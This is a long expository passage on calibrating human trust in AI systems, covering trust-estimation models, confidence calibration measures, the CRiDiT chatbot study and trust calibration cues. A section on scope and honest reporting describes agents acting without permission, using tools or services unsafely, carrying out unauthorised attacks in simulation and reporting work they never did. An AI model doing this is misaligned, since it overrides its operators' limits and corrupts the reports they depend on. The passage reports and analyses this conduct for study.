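The Beta model is the easiest to build and explain, and it suits tasks that clearly succeed or fail and whose results are known at once. It cannot update properly for an AI that reviews contracts if mistakes come to light only years later. In that case, a Kalman filter or OPTIMo can still update from the operator's behaviour, if it gives some evidence of her trust. OPTIMo can use her interventions only if the job lets her take over at any moment.

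Frequent trust estimates are useful only if trust can change that quickly and the system can respond. An estimate every three seconds may be useful for a drone that is drifting off course, but not for an assistant that drafts one report a day.

### What a good fit does not show

Researchers fit and test these models against people's own ratings, so a small error shows only that a model predicts ratings well. An operator who answers 0.80 every time out of habit is easy to predict even if her trust changes a lot. The numbers also depend on how researchers convert answers into a scale. Dagdanov and colleagues counted "neutral" as 50 percent and the next three answers as 70, 90 and 100, and they acknowledge that the real distances between answers may differ between people.

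A single number also doesn't show what kind of trust has changed. Webb and Hunt divide trust into capability, predictability and integrity. An operator who finds a robot capable but unpredictable might have the same H as one who finds it predictable but not very capable, though the two operators would need different responses.

Models that rely on the AI's record also share a weakness of Hou's design, because they can lower H after a failure that the operator never noticed. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* includes a scenario in which an unreliable robot produced the worst performance but the highest trust. This shows that different assumptions about trust can lead to opposite predictions from the same poor record, although a simulation cannot show that people would trust such a robot most.

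A model may also stop fitting once the system starts to use its estimates. Guo and Yang tested their model on recorded data, and Dagdanov and colleagues did not connect theirs to the robot's control system, so in both cases the machine behaved the same way whatever the estimate was. In a working trust management system, H affects what the AI does next, which affects the operator's trust.

Suppose researchers find that a failure has a weight of 3 for an AI that never explains its mistakes. The finished system explains each one, which reduces the real weight to 1. After two failures, an operator who started with a = 8 and b = 2 has trust of 0.67, but the model still uses the old weight and estimates it at 0.50. If the AI deserves trust of 0.67, her trust is perfectly calibrated, but the system calculates a gap of −0.17 and tries to raise it, which would make her over-trust the AI. An occasional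 rating would reveal the error, which is a reason to keep asking for ratings even after a model has predicted them well.

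## Estimating how much trust the AI deserves

The trust gap is H − M, where H is the estimate of the operator's trust and M is the estimate of how much trust the AI deserves. Even a perfect H is little use if M is wrong. M could come from the AI's score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), its track record on similar work, its confidence in a particular result, or independent checks of what it did.

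### The case at hand

Suppose an AI has classified 1,000 road images as sound or damaged. It was right about 840 of the 900 images of dry roads and 60 of the 100 images of wet ones. Its accuracy is 90 percent overall but 60 percent on wet roads.

The next image shows a wet road, and the operator's trust is 0.60, which is the correct level. A system that sets M to the overall accuracy calculates a gap of −0.30 and tries to raise her trust. If her trust were 0.90, the system would calculate no gap, although she would be over-trusting the AI by 0.30.

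This problem can arise even within one subject area. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that language models' performance varied widely between prediction tasks drawn from the same dataset. It concludes that developers have to validate a model on the specific task it will perform. Asking a model to rate its own skill from a task description was comparatively unreliable.

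The AI's track record on wet roads would give the right M, but narrow categories contain few cases. If the AI had seen only 20 wet roads and been right about 12, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 78 percent. With 120 right out of 200, the range would be 53 to 67 percent. Someone also has to realise that wet roads need their own category.

### Calibrated confidence

An AI's confidence applies to a single result, so using it might avoid the need for categories. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes three ways to estimate a language model's confidence. Software can read the probabilities the model assigned to the words it generated, ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or ask it several similar questions and measure how consistent the answers are.

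An AI's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the AI is right, so that 80 percent of the statements it makes at 80 percent confidence are correct. Calibrated trust is different, because it depends on whether the operator's attitude matches the AI's trustworthiness. If an AI claims 95 percent confidence but is right 60 percent of the time, its confidence is badly calibrated, but an operator who has learned to expect 60 percent still has calibrated trust. An AI's confidence can also be perfectly calibrated while its operator ignores it.

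ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, define three measures of calibration. Let p be the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

- The *calibration gap* is the average of p − y. It is positive when the AI is overconfident.
- *Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups answers into bands of similar confidence. It takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each band, ignores the sign, and averages the differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers.
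- The *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)². A perfect score is 0, and an AI that always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

The calibration gap can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose an AI states 90 percent confidence for half its answers and 50 percent for the other half, but is right 70 percent of the time in each half. The gap is 0, but the ECE is 0.20.

Confidence with a low ECE can still be uninformative about individual cases. An AI that is right 70 percent of the time and always reports 70 percent confidence has an ECE of 0, but its confidence is the same on a wet road as on a dry one. Researchers measure how well confidence separates successes from failures with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. To set M case by case, a system needs confidence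 with a low ECE and a high AUROC.

### How well confidence predicts success

In ConfidenceBench, 15 models answered 200 multiple-choice questions, some deliberately unknowable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and a human volunteer scored 0.105. But five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25 percent confidence each time.

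*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited AI systems that answer questions. Almost all answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, had confidence scores of 90 percent or more, so the scores hardly separated good answers from bad ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the audit's "clean" condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

Longer work produced larger errors. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of resolving, then let it try. They excluded 13, mostly because the problem was already solved or badly stated. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 100 software tasks and asked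 the same models to judge the finished code.

| Model and work | Average confidence | Success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, "clean" questions answered at 90% confidence or more | 98% | 83% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, 87 conjectures | 62% | 10% | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, coding | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, coding | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |

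The conjecture forecasts were far too high but still useful for ranking the problems. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75 percent or more, and 5 of the other 70. It kept only problems that looked solvable, which may have exaggerated the overconfidence because this tends to select problems whose difficulty the model underestimates.

The coding forecasts were of little use for ranking the tasks. Judges that saw only the task and the existing code ranked them slightly better than judges that saw the finished work, although the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution leads the judge to give too little weight to the task's difficulty. Newer models have replaced all three coding agents, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

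Some models choose tasks better after experiencing failure. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine coding contracts in a row, paying a dollar for each success and charging a dollar for each failure. Each model had a 50 percent chance of being able to do each job. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half the contracts, but GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before. Every model's stated confidence remained too high, even when it could see its own failures.

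### Predicting success from past results

A trust management system can estimate M with an assessor instead of relying on the AI's own statements. *Beyond the high score* (2025) describes an assessor as a separate model trained on test data. Given a description of an AI system and a task, the assessor estimates the likelihood of each possible result.

*No Answer Needed* (2025) built assessors that use only the text of a question to predict whether the AI will succeed, so the prediction is available before the AI starts work. It also tested probes, which make this prediction from the model's internal activity. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained language models on past questions labelled by whether a named model had answered them correctly. An assessor can work without relying on what the AI claims about itself, but it is trained on results from a particular version of the AI and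 may be out of date after an update. Probes also need access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial systems often lack.

Correcting stated confidence using past results takes fewer resources. For GPT-5.2-Codex, Kaddour and colleagues found that a standard correction reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. But it could not improve how well the forecasts ranked tasks by likelihood of success. With an AUROC of 0.58, the corrected forecasts would probably stay close to 35 percent for most tasks. Corrections also may not transfer to new work, since overconfidence can vary with the type of task. Models from the GPT-5.6 Sol family were overconfident by about 16 percentage points on questions and 51 on conjectures.

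*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) uses an algorithm that learns which decision earns the most in each situation. For each case, it uses the facts and the opinions of the person and the AI to estimate the best decision, then advises against trusting any opinion that differs from it. In data from three earlier studies, participants would have earned 10 to 38 percent more by following the algorithm.

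Henrique and Santos have not tested the method with people who can see its advice. The method also produces a yes or no for each opinion, whereas M is a level between 0 and 1. If the algorithm can reliably identify the best decision, a team might do better to treat it as another adviser than to use it only to judge the first.

### Staying within scope and reporting honestly

Accuracy is too narrow a measure for an agent that can send messages, run programs or use outside services, because it can finish a task correctly and still do something its operator never authorised. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, published by CNA). In internal tests, the model had gone ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes tried to use external tools when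 this could be unsafe, and at times failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done.

According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the same model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without help. If M were based only on completed tasks, it would have risen for this model, even though OpenAI judged the model too unreliable to release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. Training an agent to persist can make it both more capable and less trustworthy.

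Suppose an agent finishes 95 of 100 tasks. In 10 of those 95 it uses an outside service without permission, and in 5 others it reports a test that it never ran. M is 0.95 if it counts every finished task, but 0.80 if it counts only finished tasks that the agent kept within scope and reported honestly.

Even the lower figure gives a skipped test the same weight as an unauthorised login to a hospital database. A better design would keep a separate M for capability, scope and honesty, and compare each with the operator's trust in that quality. An operator might then rightly trust the agent to finish the job while closely monitoring its permissions.

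Scope and honesty are in some ways easier to check than correctness. Software can compare a log of the agent's actions with a list of permitted ones, and compare the agent's final report with the same log. Neither check requires assessing the quality of the work, but both require a log that the agent cannot alter, and the first requires precisely written permissions. Serious violations may also be too rare to appear in a short record. If an agent commits none in 100 independent tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent.

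### When the AI grades itself

In Hou's design, a mistake that the robot and the operator share can hide a gap. An error in the robot's self-assessment can also do active harm. Let D be the trust the AI really deserves and e the error in its self-assessment. If the system relies on that assessment alone, then:

M = D + e

H − M = H − D − e

If the system's estimate of the trust the AI deserves, D, has an error of e, the calculated gap is zero when the operator's trust, H, equals D + e. Even if the rest of the loop works perfectly, it will therefore leave the operator's trust wrong by e.

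The coding results show how large e could be. Gemini 3 Pro's average confidence was 0.77 and its success rate was 0.22. Suppose an operator's trust in it is 0.30, only 0.08 too high. A system that used the model's confidence as M would calculate a gap of −0.47 and try to raise her trust. If it raised her trust to 0.77, the comparator would show no gap, but her over-trust would have grown from 0.08 to 0.55.

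Dishonest reports are harder to correct than general overconfidence because they can be concentrated in the cases where the agent failed. Suppose an agent succeeds at 70 of 100 tasks and reports 20 of its 30 failures as successes. A track record built from its reports gives an M of 0.90, and any assessor or correction trained on that record inherits the error. This can happen without intent to deceive. Developers may unknowingly select for flattering reports if the system gives more autonomy to agents with a high M and they keep the versions that get the most done.

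Asking another model to grade the work is only a partial remedy. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own code 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also preferred GPT's code to its own, and each model was overconfident about both sets of code. When all three models forecast success before the work began, they agreed on 87 percent of tasks, but only 13 percent of those shared forecasts were right. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes.

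Telling the judge to look for bugs worked better, cutting Claude's overestimate from 34 points to 20, but across the study it more than doubled the cost per task. The remaining overestimate is still above the threshold of 0.15 (15 points) used in the earlier examples.

### Checks from outside

An independent auditor can test an agent in situations that the developer did not choose. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation. Such a test can give M a starting value for scope-keeping. The test cannot track changes after release, and an agent may behave differently in real work.

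During use, the operator's organisation can check a sample of finished tasks, which it should choose at random. Checking only results that look suspicious will make the AI seem less accurate than it is, and checking only low-confidence results will miss its confident mistakes.

Even a strict check may test the wrong thing. Khaitan and colleagues verified the mathematical results with Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. Two of the model's answers were correct only because the problem statements had left out a condition, so they did not answer the questions mathematicians had intended. Khaitan and colleagues counted both as failures, but a system that recorded only whether Lean accepted the proof would have counted them as successes.

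When the true outcome arrives late, a system can use it to correct earlier estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small language model to state its confidence at every step of a task. Once the task had succeeded or failed, each statement was scored as 1 − (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y the outcome. If the real chance of success is 0.30, stating 0.30 scores 0.79 on average and stating 0.90 scores only 0.43, so the training rewards the model for stating its chance of success accurately rather than overstating it.

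In a simulated household, this reduced the agent's ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing its success rate. The trained agent became better at recognising from the first step which tasks it would fail. It had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, a distinction an operator needs when deciding whether to interrupt. Real outcomes may also take months to arrive, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

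Until then, a range represents the uncertainty in M better than a single figure. With 12 successes in 20 wet-road images, the system could report M as 0.39 to 0.78. An operator's trust of 0.70 would fall inside the range, so the record would not justify changing it, but trust of 0.95 would clearly be too high. *PIE* (2025) similarly uses scored past examples to estimate an interval for the quality of each new piece of generated text.

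A range based on past results covers only the uncertainty from having few cases. It does not account for an update to the AI, a new kind of road, or a record that the AI filled with its own favourable reports. In that last case, more data would make the range narrower without making it more accurate.

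## Deciding when trust is miscalibrated

Once a system has estimates of the operator's trust (H) and of the trust the AI deserves (M), it needs a rule for when to step in. Hou's design steps in when H and M differ by more than a threshold (a gap criterion). Okamura and Yamada's drone software stepped in only when misplaced trust led the operator to make the wrong choice between relying on the AI and doing the work herself (a decision criterion). For the same operator, one rule can call for stepping in when the other does not.

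### The gap criterion and the decision criterion

The decision criterion needs the operator's own success rate as well as the AI's. Okamura and Yamada define over-trust by two conditions, which must hold together:

- The operator expects the AI to do the task better than she would.
- In fact, she would do it better than the AI.

Under-trust reverses both conditions. The system does not need to estimate H, because it infers the first condition from the operator's choice. If she presses Auto, she presumably expects the AI to do better. The system checks the second condition by comparing the two success rates.

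*Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* (Okamura, 2020) assigns the job of detecting miscalibrated trust to a separate program, the "trust calibration AI". This program independently determines who should do the task, compares its answer with the operator's choice and prompts the operator if the two differ. The operator still makes the final decision.

The table applies both criteria to two invented operators, with a threshold of 0.10. Each operator knows her own success rate and chooses whichever party she expects to do better.

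| | First operator | Second operator |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (H) | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Deserved trust (M) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Own success rate | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Gap | +0.15 | +0.08 |
| Her choice | AI | AI |
| Better choice | AI | Manual |
| Gap criterion | Warns her | Does nothing |
| Decision criterion | Does nothing | Warns her |

The first operator trusts the AI too much, but she is right to rely on it. If a warning pushed her trust below 0.60, she would take over and lose ten points of accuracy. The second operator's trust is closer to the correct level, yet relying on the AI lowers her accuracy by five points. No threshold can flag only the second operator, because any threshold low enough to flag her gap of 0.08 also flags the first operator's gap of 0.15.

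The gap criterion has the advantage of acting earlier. Suppose the AI gets worse and M falls to 0.55 while the first operator's trust stays at 0.85. Her over-trust, which was harmless before, now leads her to the wrong choice. The decision criterion would trigger a warning only at that point, whereas the gap criterion would already have triggered one.

The decision criterion can also misidentify the mistake. If an inspector judges the drone correctly but wrongly chooses Manual because she overestimates her own ability, she counts as under-trusting the drone.

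The second operator's true success rate may be hard to estimate. Okamura and Yamada assumed that people would do worse than the drone in fine weather and better in the storm, and their results confirmed it. For real work, they suggest measuring the operator's success in practice trials. But if she gets 15 of 20 practice images right, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53 to 89 percent. That range is too wide to show whether she is better than an AI with a success rate of 70 percent. Choosing the worse of the two does little harm, though, when their rates are close.

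People also have reasons besides accuracy to use an AI. Okamura and Yamada propose multiplying the operator's success rate by a coefficient, γ, which is below 1 when she has good reasons to avoid manual work, such as another task to finish. Whoever sets γ therefore helps decide what counts as over-trust. With γ at 0.9, for example, the second operator's adjusted success rate is 0.675 instead of 0.75, and relying on the AI is no longer a mistake.

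### CRiDiT, a gap criterion in operation

In *CRiDiT* (Computational Risk-Sensitive biDirectional Trust), Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that estimates H and M, compares them and responds to the gap. Fifteen people used it for tasks in hiring, corporate finance or law, five in each field. Their 15 sessions produced 144 logged steps.

The loop was only partly automatic. A researcher secretly altered some of the participants' requests so that the chatbot would give a flawed answer, correct an earlier one or add an explanation. The researcher also recorded whether each event counted for or against the chatbot's trustworthiness, and how strongly. Once a session had started, only these judgements could change M.

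CRiDiT combines the evidence using Dempster–Shafer theory, which divides belief among "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "undecided". M is the weight on "trustworthy" plus half the weight on "undecided". The table shows the effect of one fault of the highest severity, calculated from the published formulas.

| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Undecided | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 0.850 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.925 |
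| Evidence from the fault | 0.054 | 0.504 | 0.442 | |
| After combining them | 0.699 | 0.235 | 0.066 | 0.732 |

The conflict between the starting belief and the fault is 0.850 × 0.504, or 0.428. The best-known version of the theory would discard this conflicting part, which can hide strong negative evidence. CRiDiT instead divides it in the ratio 0.850 to 0.504, returning 0.269 to "trustworthy" and 0.159 to "untrustworthy". Ding and colleagues chose the weights for each kind of event during pilot sessions and did not validate them.

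The first value of H is the average of a participant's questionnaire answers, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The participant then accepts or rejects each reply from the chatbot, and rates its reliability and predictability, their own confidence and how critical the task is. The choice to accept or reject gets about 85 percent of the weight in the new H, and the ratings get the rest, so H mostly measures reliance rather than trust. The questionnaire is also flawed because greater concern about privacy raises the initial H.

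The thresholds were lower for higher-risk domains, at 0.08 for hiring, 0.07 for finance and 0.06 for law. When CRiDiT detects over-trust, it prompts the participant to verify the output, and under the policy the chatbot should explain its limits. When it detects under-trust, it informs the participant that the system generally performs well, and the policy is to offer a correction or an explanation.

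### One legal session

The table follows a participant with no legal background through the main steps of a session.

| Step | Event | H | M | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Session opens | 0.658 | 0.925 | −0.267 |
| 3 | First fault | 0.658 | 0.730 | −0.072 |
| 4 | Participant reports more trust | 0.876 | 0.730 | +0.146 |
| 5 | Second fault | 0.876 | 0.492 | +0.384 |
| 6 | Participant reacts to it | 0.650 | 0.492 | +0.158 |
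| 8 | Correction | 0.695 | 0.730 | −0.035 |
| 9 | Participant notices an inconsistency in the correction | 0.650 | 0.730 | −0.080 |
| 10 | After an explanation | 0.737 | 0.730 | +0.007 |

At step 3 the chatbot got worse and the participant's trust did not change, but the gap shrank because M had started too high. CRiDiT therefore recorded an unnoticed fault as an improvement in calibration.

The remaining gap of 0.072 was above the legal threshold, but Ding and colleagues report that it triggered no response. They also found the wrong threshold in the logs of four of the 15 sessions, which might explain the lack of response.

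The large gap at step 5 is partly due to timing. CRiDiT lowers M as soon as the researcher records a fault, but it cannot update H until the participant has read and rated the answer. It therefore registered severe over-trust before the participant could notice the problem. After the participant reacted, the gap was less than half as large.

### What happened across the sessions

Every session started with a status of under-trust, before the participant had asked the chatbot anything. The initial M of 0.925 was the language model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, while the initial H ranged from 0.540 to 0.746. A high MMLU score does not show that a model can assess evidence in an employment dispute. A mistaken under-trust status could also do harm, because CRiDiT's message for under-trust encourages people to rely on the system. Ding and colleagues now recommend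 starting from evidence about similar tasks, or reporting no calibration status until there is enough evidence.

H did not change after 16 of the 25 recorded faults. The participants may have missed these faults or considered them unimportant. But the published formula counts acceptances and rejections cumulatively, so any new decision should change H at least slightly. Some of the unchanged values may therefore come from the software or its logs, so they are weak evidence that trust stayed the same.

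The fixed warnings to verify the output usually left H unchanged. When a warning appeared without any other intervention, H stayed the same at 21 of 26 over-trust steps and at 19 of 29 well-calibrated steps, where the design called for no warning.

Corrections narrowed the gap in all six over-trust cases, whereas explanations that added information without correcting the answer narrowed it in only one of four. This difference arises partly because CRiDiT counts a correction as evidence of trustworthiness, which raises M, while this kind of explanation cannot raise M. Trust did not generally fall after the corrections, and in three of the six cases it rose. If a correction really makes the AI more reliable, raising M is a legitimate way to close the gap. In this study, however, M rose because a researcher had recorded the correction as positive evidence.

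The study also cannot show what caused changes in trust. The researcher chose when to intervene, and 8 of the 21 interventions came within two steps of a fall in H, when trust might have recovered anyway. Participants could also see the estimates on screen, which may have influenced their ratings. The finding about the starting score is more secure because it follows from how CRiDiT calculates the gap.

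### Measuring miscalibration by lost reward

A system can also judge calibration by its results, without estimating H or M. Henrique and Santos define the trust calibration distance, T, as the reward a team would have earned by making the best decision every time, minus the reward it actually earned:

T = best possible reward − actual reward

One dataset comes from 21 endoscopists who diagnosed lesions from videos, first alone and then after seeing an AI's opinion. A correct diagnosis earned one point and a wrong one lost a point.

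| Source of the diagnoses | Reward | T |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect decisions | 8,619 | 0 |
| Endoscopists alone | 5,229 | 3,390 |
| AI alone | 6,303 | 2,316 |
| Endoscopists with AI | 5,979 | 2,640 |
| Best algorithm | 7,858 | 761 |

Henrique and Santos use the algorithm in the last row, a contextual bandit, to indicate which opinions a team should trust. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because the algorithm has to learn from its rewards which arm pays best in each situation.

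The reported gains of 10 to 38 percent roughly match the improvement over always following the AI. In the main results, the best algorithm earned 14 to 51 percent more than the teams actually did. However, a different algorithm was best for each of the three datasets, and a poor choice could worsen results. On the endoscopy data, one algorithm earned 4,380 points, fewer than the endoscopists earned alone.

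T also counts errors that don't come from misplaced trust. If a doctor and an AI both miss the same lesion, T increases even though the doctor had no correct opinion to trust. T is therefore better described as measuring all the team's decision errors, some of which come from trusting the wrong party.

The algorithm also needs to learn the true outcome of each decision immediately, which is rarely possible in medicine. There is now some evidence from live use in settings where outcomes do arrive quickly. In *Dynamic Trust Calibration*, Henrique (2026) reports experiments with 500 participants in which people performed significantly better when they could see which opinions the algorithm indicated they should trust.

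### False alarms

A system that compares two uncertain estimates will sometimes detect a gap that does not exist. Guo and Yang's model had a typical error of about 0.07 in predicting trust ratings. If M has an independent error of the same size and both errors are normally distributed, a system with a threshold of 0.10 would wrongly flag a perfectly calibrated operator in about 31 percent of checks. Raising the threshold to 0.20 would reduce this to about 4 percent, but the system would then detect a real gap of 0.15 only about 31 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent at the lower threshold.

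Most alarms could be false even with the more sensitive threshold. If 90 of every 100 checks involve a calibrated operator and 10 involve a real gap of 0.15, the system will raise about 28 false alarms and 7 true ones.

CRiDiT's thresholds were lower still. Ding and colleagues recalculated how many of the 144 steps would trigger a response at different thresholds.

| Threshold | Steps that trigger a response |
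|---|---|
| 0.06 | 79% |
| 0.10 | 64% |
| 0.15 | 49% |
| 0.20 | 39% |
| 0.30 | 9% |

The gap exceeded the threshold set for its field at 103 steps, or 72 percent. Legal sessions carried the greatest risk and had the strictest threshold, but they exceeded it least often, at 64 percent of steps, because their gaps were smaller. The number of false alarms among the 103 is unknown because the study had no independent measure of trust.

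The decision criterion also produces false alarms, because a single choice may reflect haste or a slip. Okamura and Yamada's software therefore warned participants only if they wrongly chose Auto at the current checkpoint and at one or both of the previous two. Suppose an operator does not over-trust the drone but presses Auto at 20 percent of storm checkpoints to save time. If her choices are independent, this rule flags her at 7 percent of storm checkpoints instead of 20. An operator who presses Auto at 90 percent of them is still flagged at 89 percent.

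### Delay and oscillation

Waiting for a second wrong choice delays the warning. In Okamura and Yamada's experiment, no warning could appear at the first checkpoint of the storm. This delay hardly matters when looking for potholes, but a driver may not get a second chance to take over from a failing car.

Delay can also make a system correct the same mistake twice. Suppose each message changes the operator's trust by 0.20, M stays constant and the system's reading of the gap is always one step old. With a threshold of 0.10, the following happens:

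| Step | Real gap | System's reading | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.20 | +0.20 | Warns |
| 2 | 0 | +0.20 | Warns again |
| 3 | −0.20 | 0 | None |
| 4 | −0.20 | −0.20 | Reassures |
| 5 | 0 | −0.20 | Reassures again |
| 6 | +0.20 | 0 | None |
| 7 | +0.20 | +0.20 | Warns |

If a system's trust reading lags behind the operator's actual trust, the system may keep issuing warnings after the first one has fixed the problem. The operator's trust could then swing between too high and too low indefinitely. The system could avoid this by waiting after each message until its reading reflects that message's effect. Smaller changes would also help, but they would correct real over-trust more slowly.

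The decision criterion can also oscillate. If the AI's success rate keeps rising above and falling below the operator's own, the system may keep prompting her to switch. Okamura and Yamada acknowledge that their method does not guarantee her behaviour will settle, and suggest using ideas from control theory to improve it.

### Is trust the right quantity to regulate?

Some researchers argue that a system should not try to regulate trust at all. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies with objective measures of whether people relied on AI appropriately, and argues that trust measures do not show whether they did. Appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. An operator who accepts everything from an AI that is right 95 percent of the time may have perfectly calibrated trust even though she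 accepts every mistake it makes.

Lowering trust may not reduce reliance. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students reported low trust in AI but relied on it heavily, partly because they could use it without anyone judging them. One student knew that AI makes mistakes but said, "I use it way more than I probably should."

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object more broadly that justified trust in an AI's claim is little guide to whether a decision based on it is good. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in thick fog as a storm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker justifiably trusts the claim about distance and takes the path, but finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury.

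Benk and Sokol distinguish between small-world problems, whose possible situations and outcomes are known, and large-world problems, where some of these cannot be known. They argue that trust calibration makes three assumptions that often fail in large worlds:

- *There is a correct answer against which to judge the AI.* Nobody at the fork can know which path will prevent an injury.
- *The standard for judging the AI stays the same.* In practice, advice may change what a person wants, and so what counts as good advice.
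- *The goals and options are already settled.* The hiker could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone more experienced.

On this view, relying on an AI is only one strategy for dealing with uncertainty. A system that checks whether the hiker trusts the tool too much may never check whether taking either path is sensible. Benk and Sokol would rather have AI help people work out their goals and options and choose a strategy. They do not claim that trust is irrelevant, and they accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems. They concede that judging the process is difficult, because most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice successful after the injury.

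Replacing trust with reliance would not answer this objection, since appropriate reliance also requires a correct answer. Reliance can also be hard to observe. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that records of chatbot conversations show what users say next, but mostly not what they believe or later decide. Heavy use of an AI also doesn't show that it deserves trust.

Trust helps to explain reliance and may help to predict it. A system that measured only the students' heavy reliance on AI might warn them that AI makes mistakes, which they already knew. Their low trust shows that they relied on AI for some other reason, so making it less embarrassing to ask a teacher might work better.

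Measuring trust could also warn of a bad decision in advance, whereas reliance is visible only after the operator decides. This works only if trust predicts her next decision. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) sets out to test the hypothesis that people who report high trust after one decision will accept more incorrect advice in the next. Earlier work it cites found that a general tendency to trust did not predict reliance, so a system would at least need to track trust in the particular AI.

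Lee and See's idea of functional specificity also partly answers Benk and Sokol, because it covers the hiker's mistake. The hiker had good reason to trust the tool about distance but none to trust it about safety in a storm. A system with a separate M for each function could warn the hiker that the tool had not considered shelter, but only if its designers had thought of shelter. Even then, it would not tell the hiker to wait for the fog to clear.

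The objection is a good reason not to use H − M as the only trigger in every kind of work. For pothole inspection, where success is well defined, the decision criterion is a better basis for deciding when to interrupt an operator, and H can help choose the response or give early warning. If nobody can say what M should be, the system should not report a gap.

Ding and colleagues propose a different change, which is to judge the evidence behind the two estimates instead of subtracting one from the other. A gap of +0.20 does not by itself show whether the AI has got worse or the operator has become overconfident in it. Recording what changed each estimate would help, but the system would also need an independent check on at least one of them. Ding and colleagues suggest tasks in which people choose between options of known quality, so that choosing the worse one reveals a human error. They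 have not yet built this version.

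## Changing what the AI tells the operator

The mildest response to a trust gap is to change only the words, sounds or figures that the AI presents to the operator. The AI goes on inspecting roads or suggesting diagnoses as before.

To show that monitoring trust is worthwhile, an experiment on such messages needs three groups: one that never gets the message, one that always gets it, and one that gets it only when the system detects a problem. If the last two groups do equally well, a permanent label would be enough and the system would not need to estimate trust.

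### Trust calibration cues

The drone experiment by Okamura and Yamada had the first and third groups but not the second. They call their messages "trust calibration cues". If the software detected over-trust when a participant pressed Auto, a cue appeared beside the button for two seconds or played as a sound. Four groups each received a different cue, and a fifth received none. Of the 194 participants, 78 steered the drone away from the checkpoints and ran out of time, which left 116.

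| Cue | People | Manual choices, fine weather | Manual choices, storm | Accuracy in storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Tone falling from 400 to 250 Hz | 22 | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea." | 29 | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon drone with expressive eyes | 19 | 20% | 37% | 62% |

All four groups with cues chose Manual significantly more often in the storm than in fine weather, while the group without cues did not. Okamura and Yamada report the size of this change as partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1 and is larger when people in a group change more consistently. It was 0.69 for the written warning, between 0.21 and 0.35 for the other three cues, and 0.04 without a cue. During the storm, only the group given the written warning chose Manual significantly more often than the group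 without cues.

The written warning also improved sensitivity, a measure of how well inspections separated damaged roads from sound ones. Sensitivity was 0.92 with the warning and 0.38 without a cue, a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation. Guessing would give 0. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups, but the 12-point gain from the written warning is close to what the change in choices would produce. In storms, manual inspection succeeded 86 percent of the time and automatic inspection 50 percent. A group that chose Manual 63 percent of the time should therefore have been right about 73 percent of the time, and one that chose it 22 percent of the time about 58 percent. The gain is probably real, although six storm checkpoints per person were too few to establish it.

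Okamura and Yamada suggest that the written warning worked best because it mentioned the "choice", which indicated what the participant could do next. The triangle was easy to see but did not suggest an action. They tentatively advise that a cue should do both. Participants may also have simply obeyed the written warning. The researchers recorded participants' choices but did not ask how much they trusted the drone.

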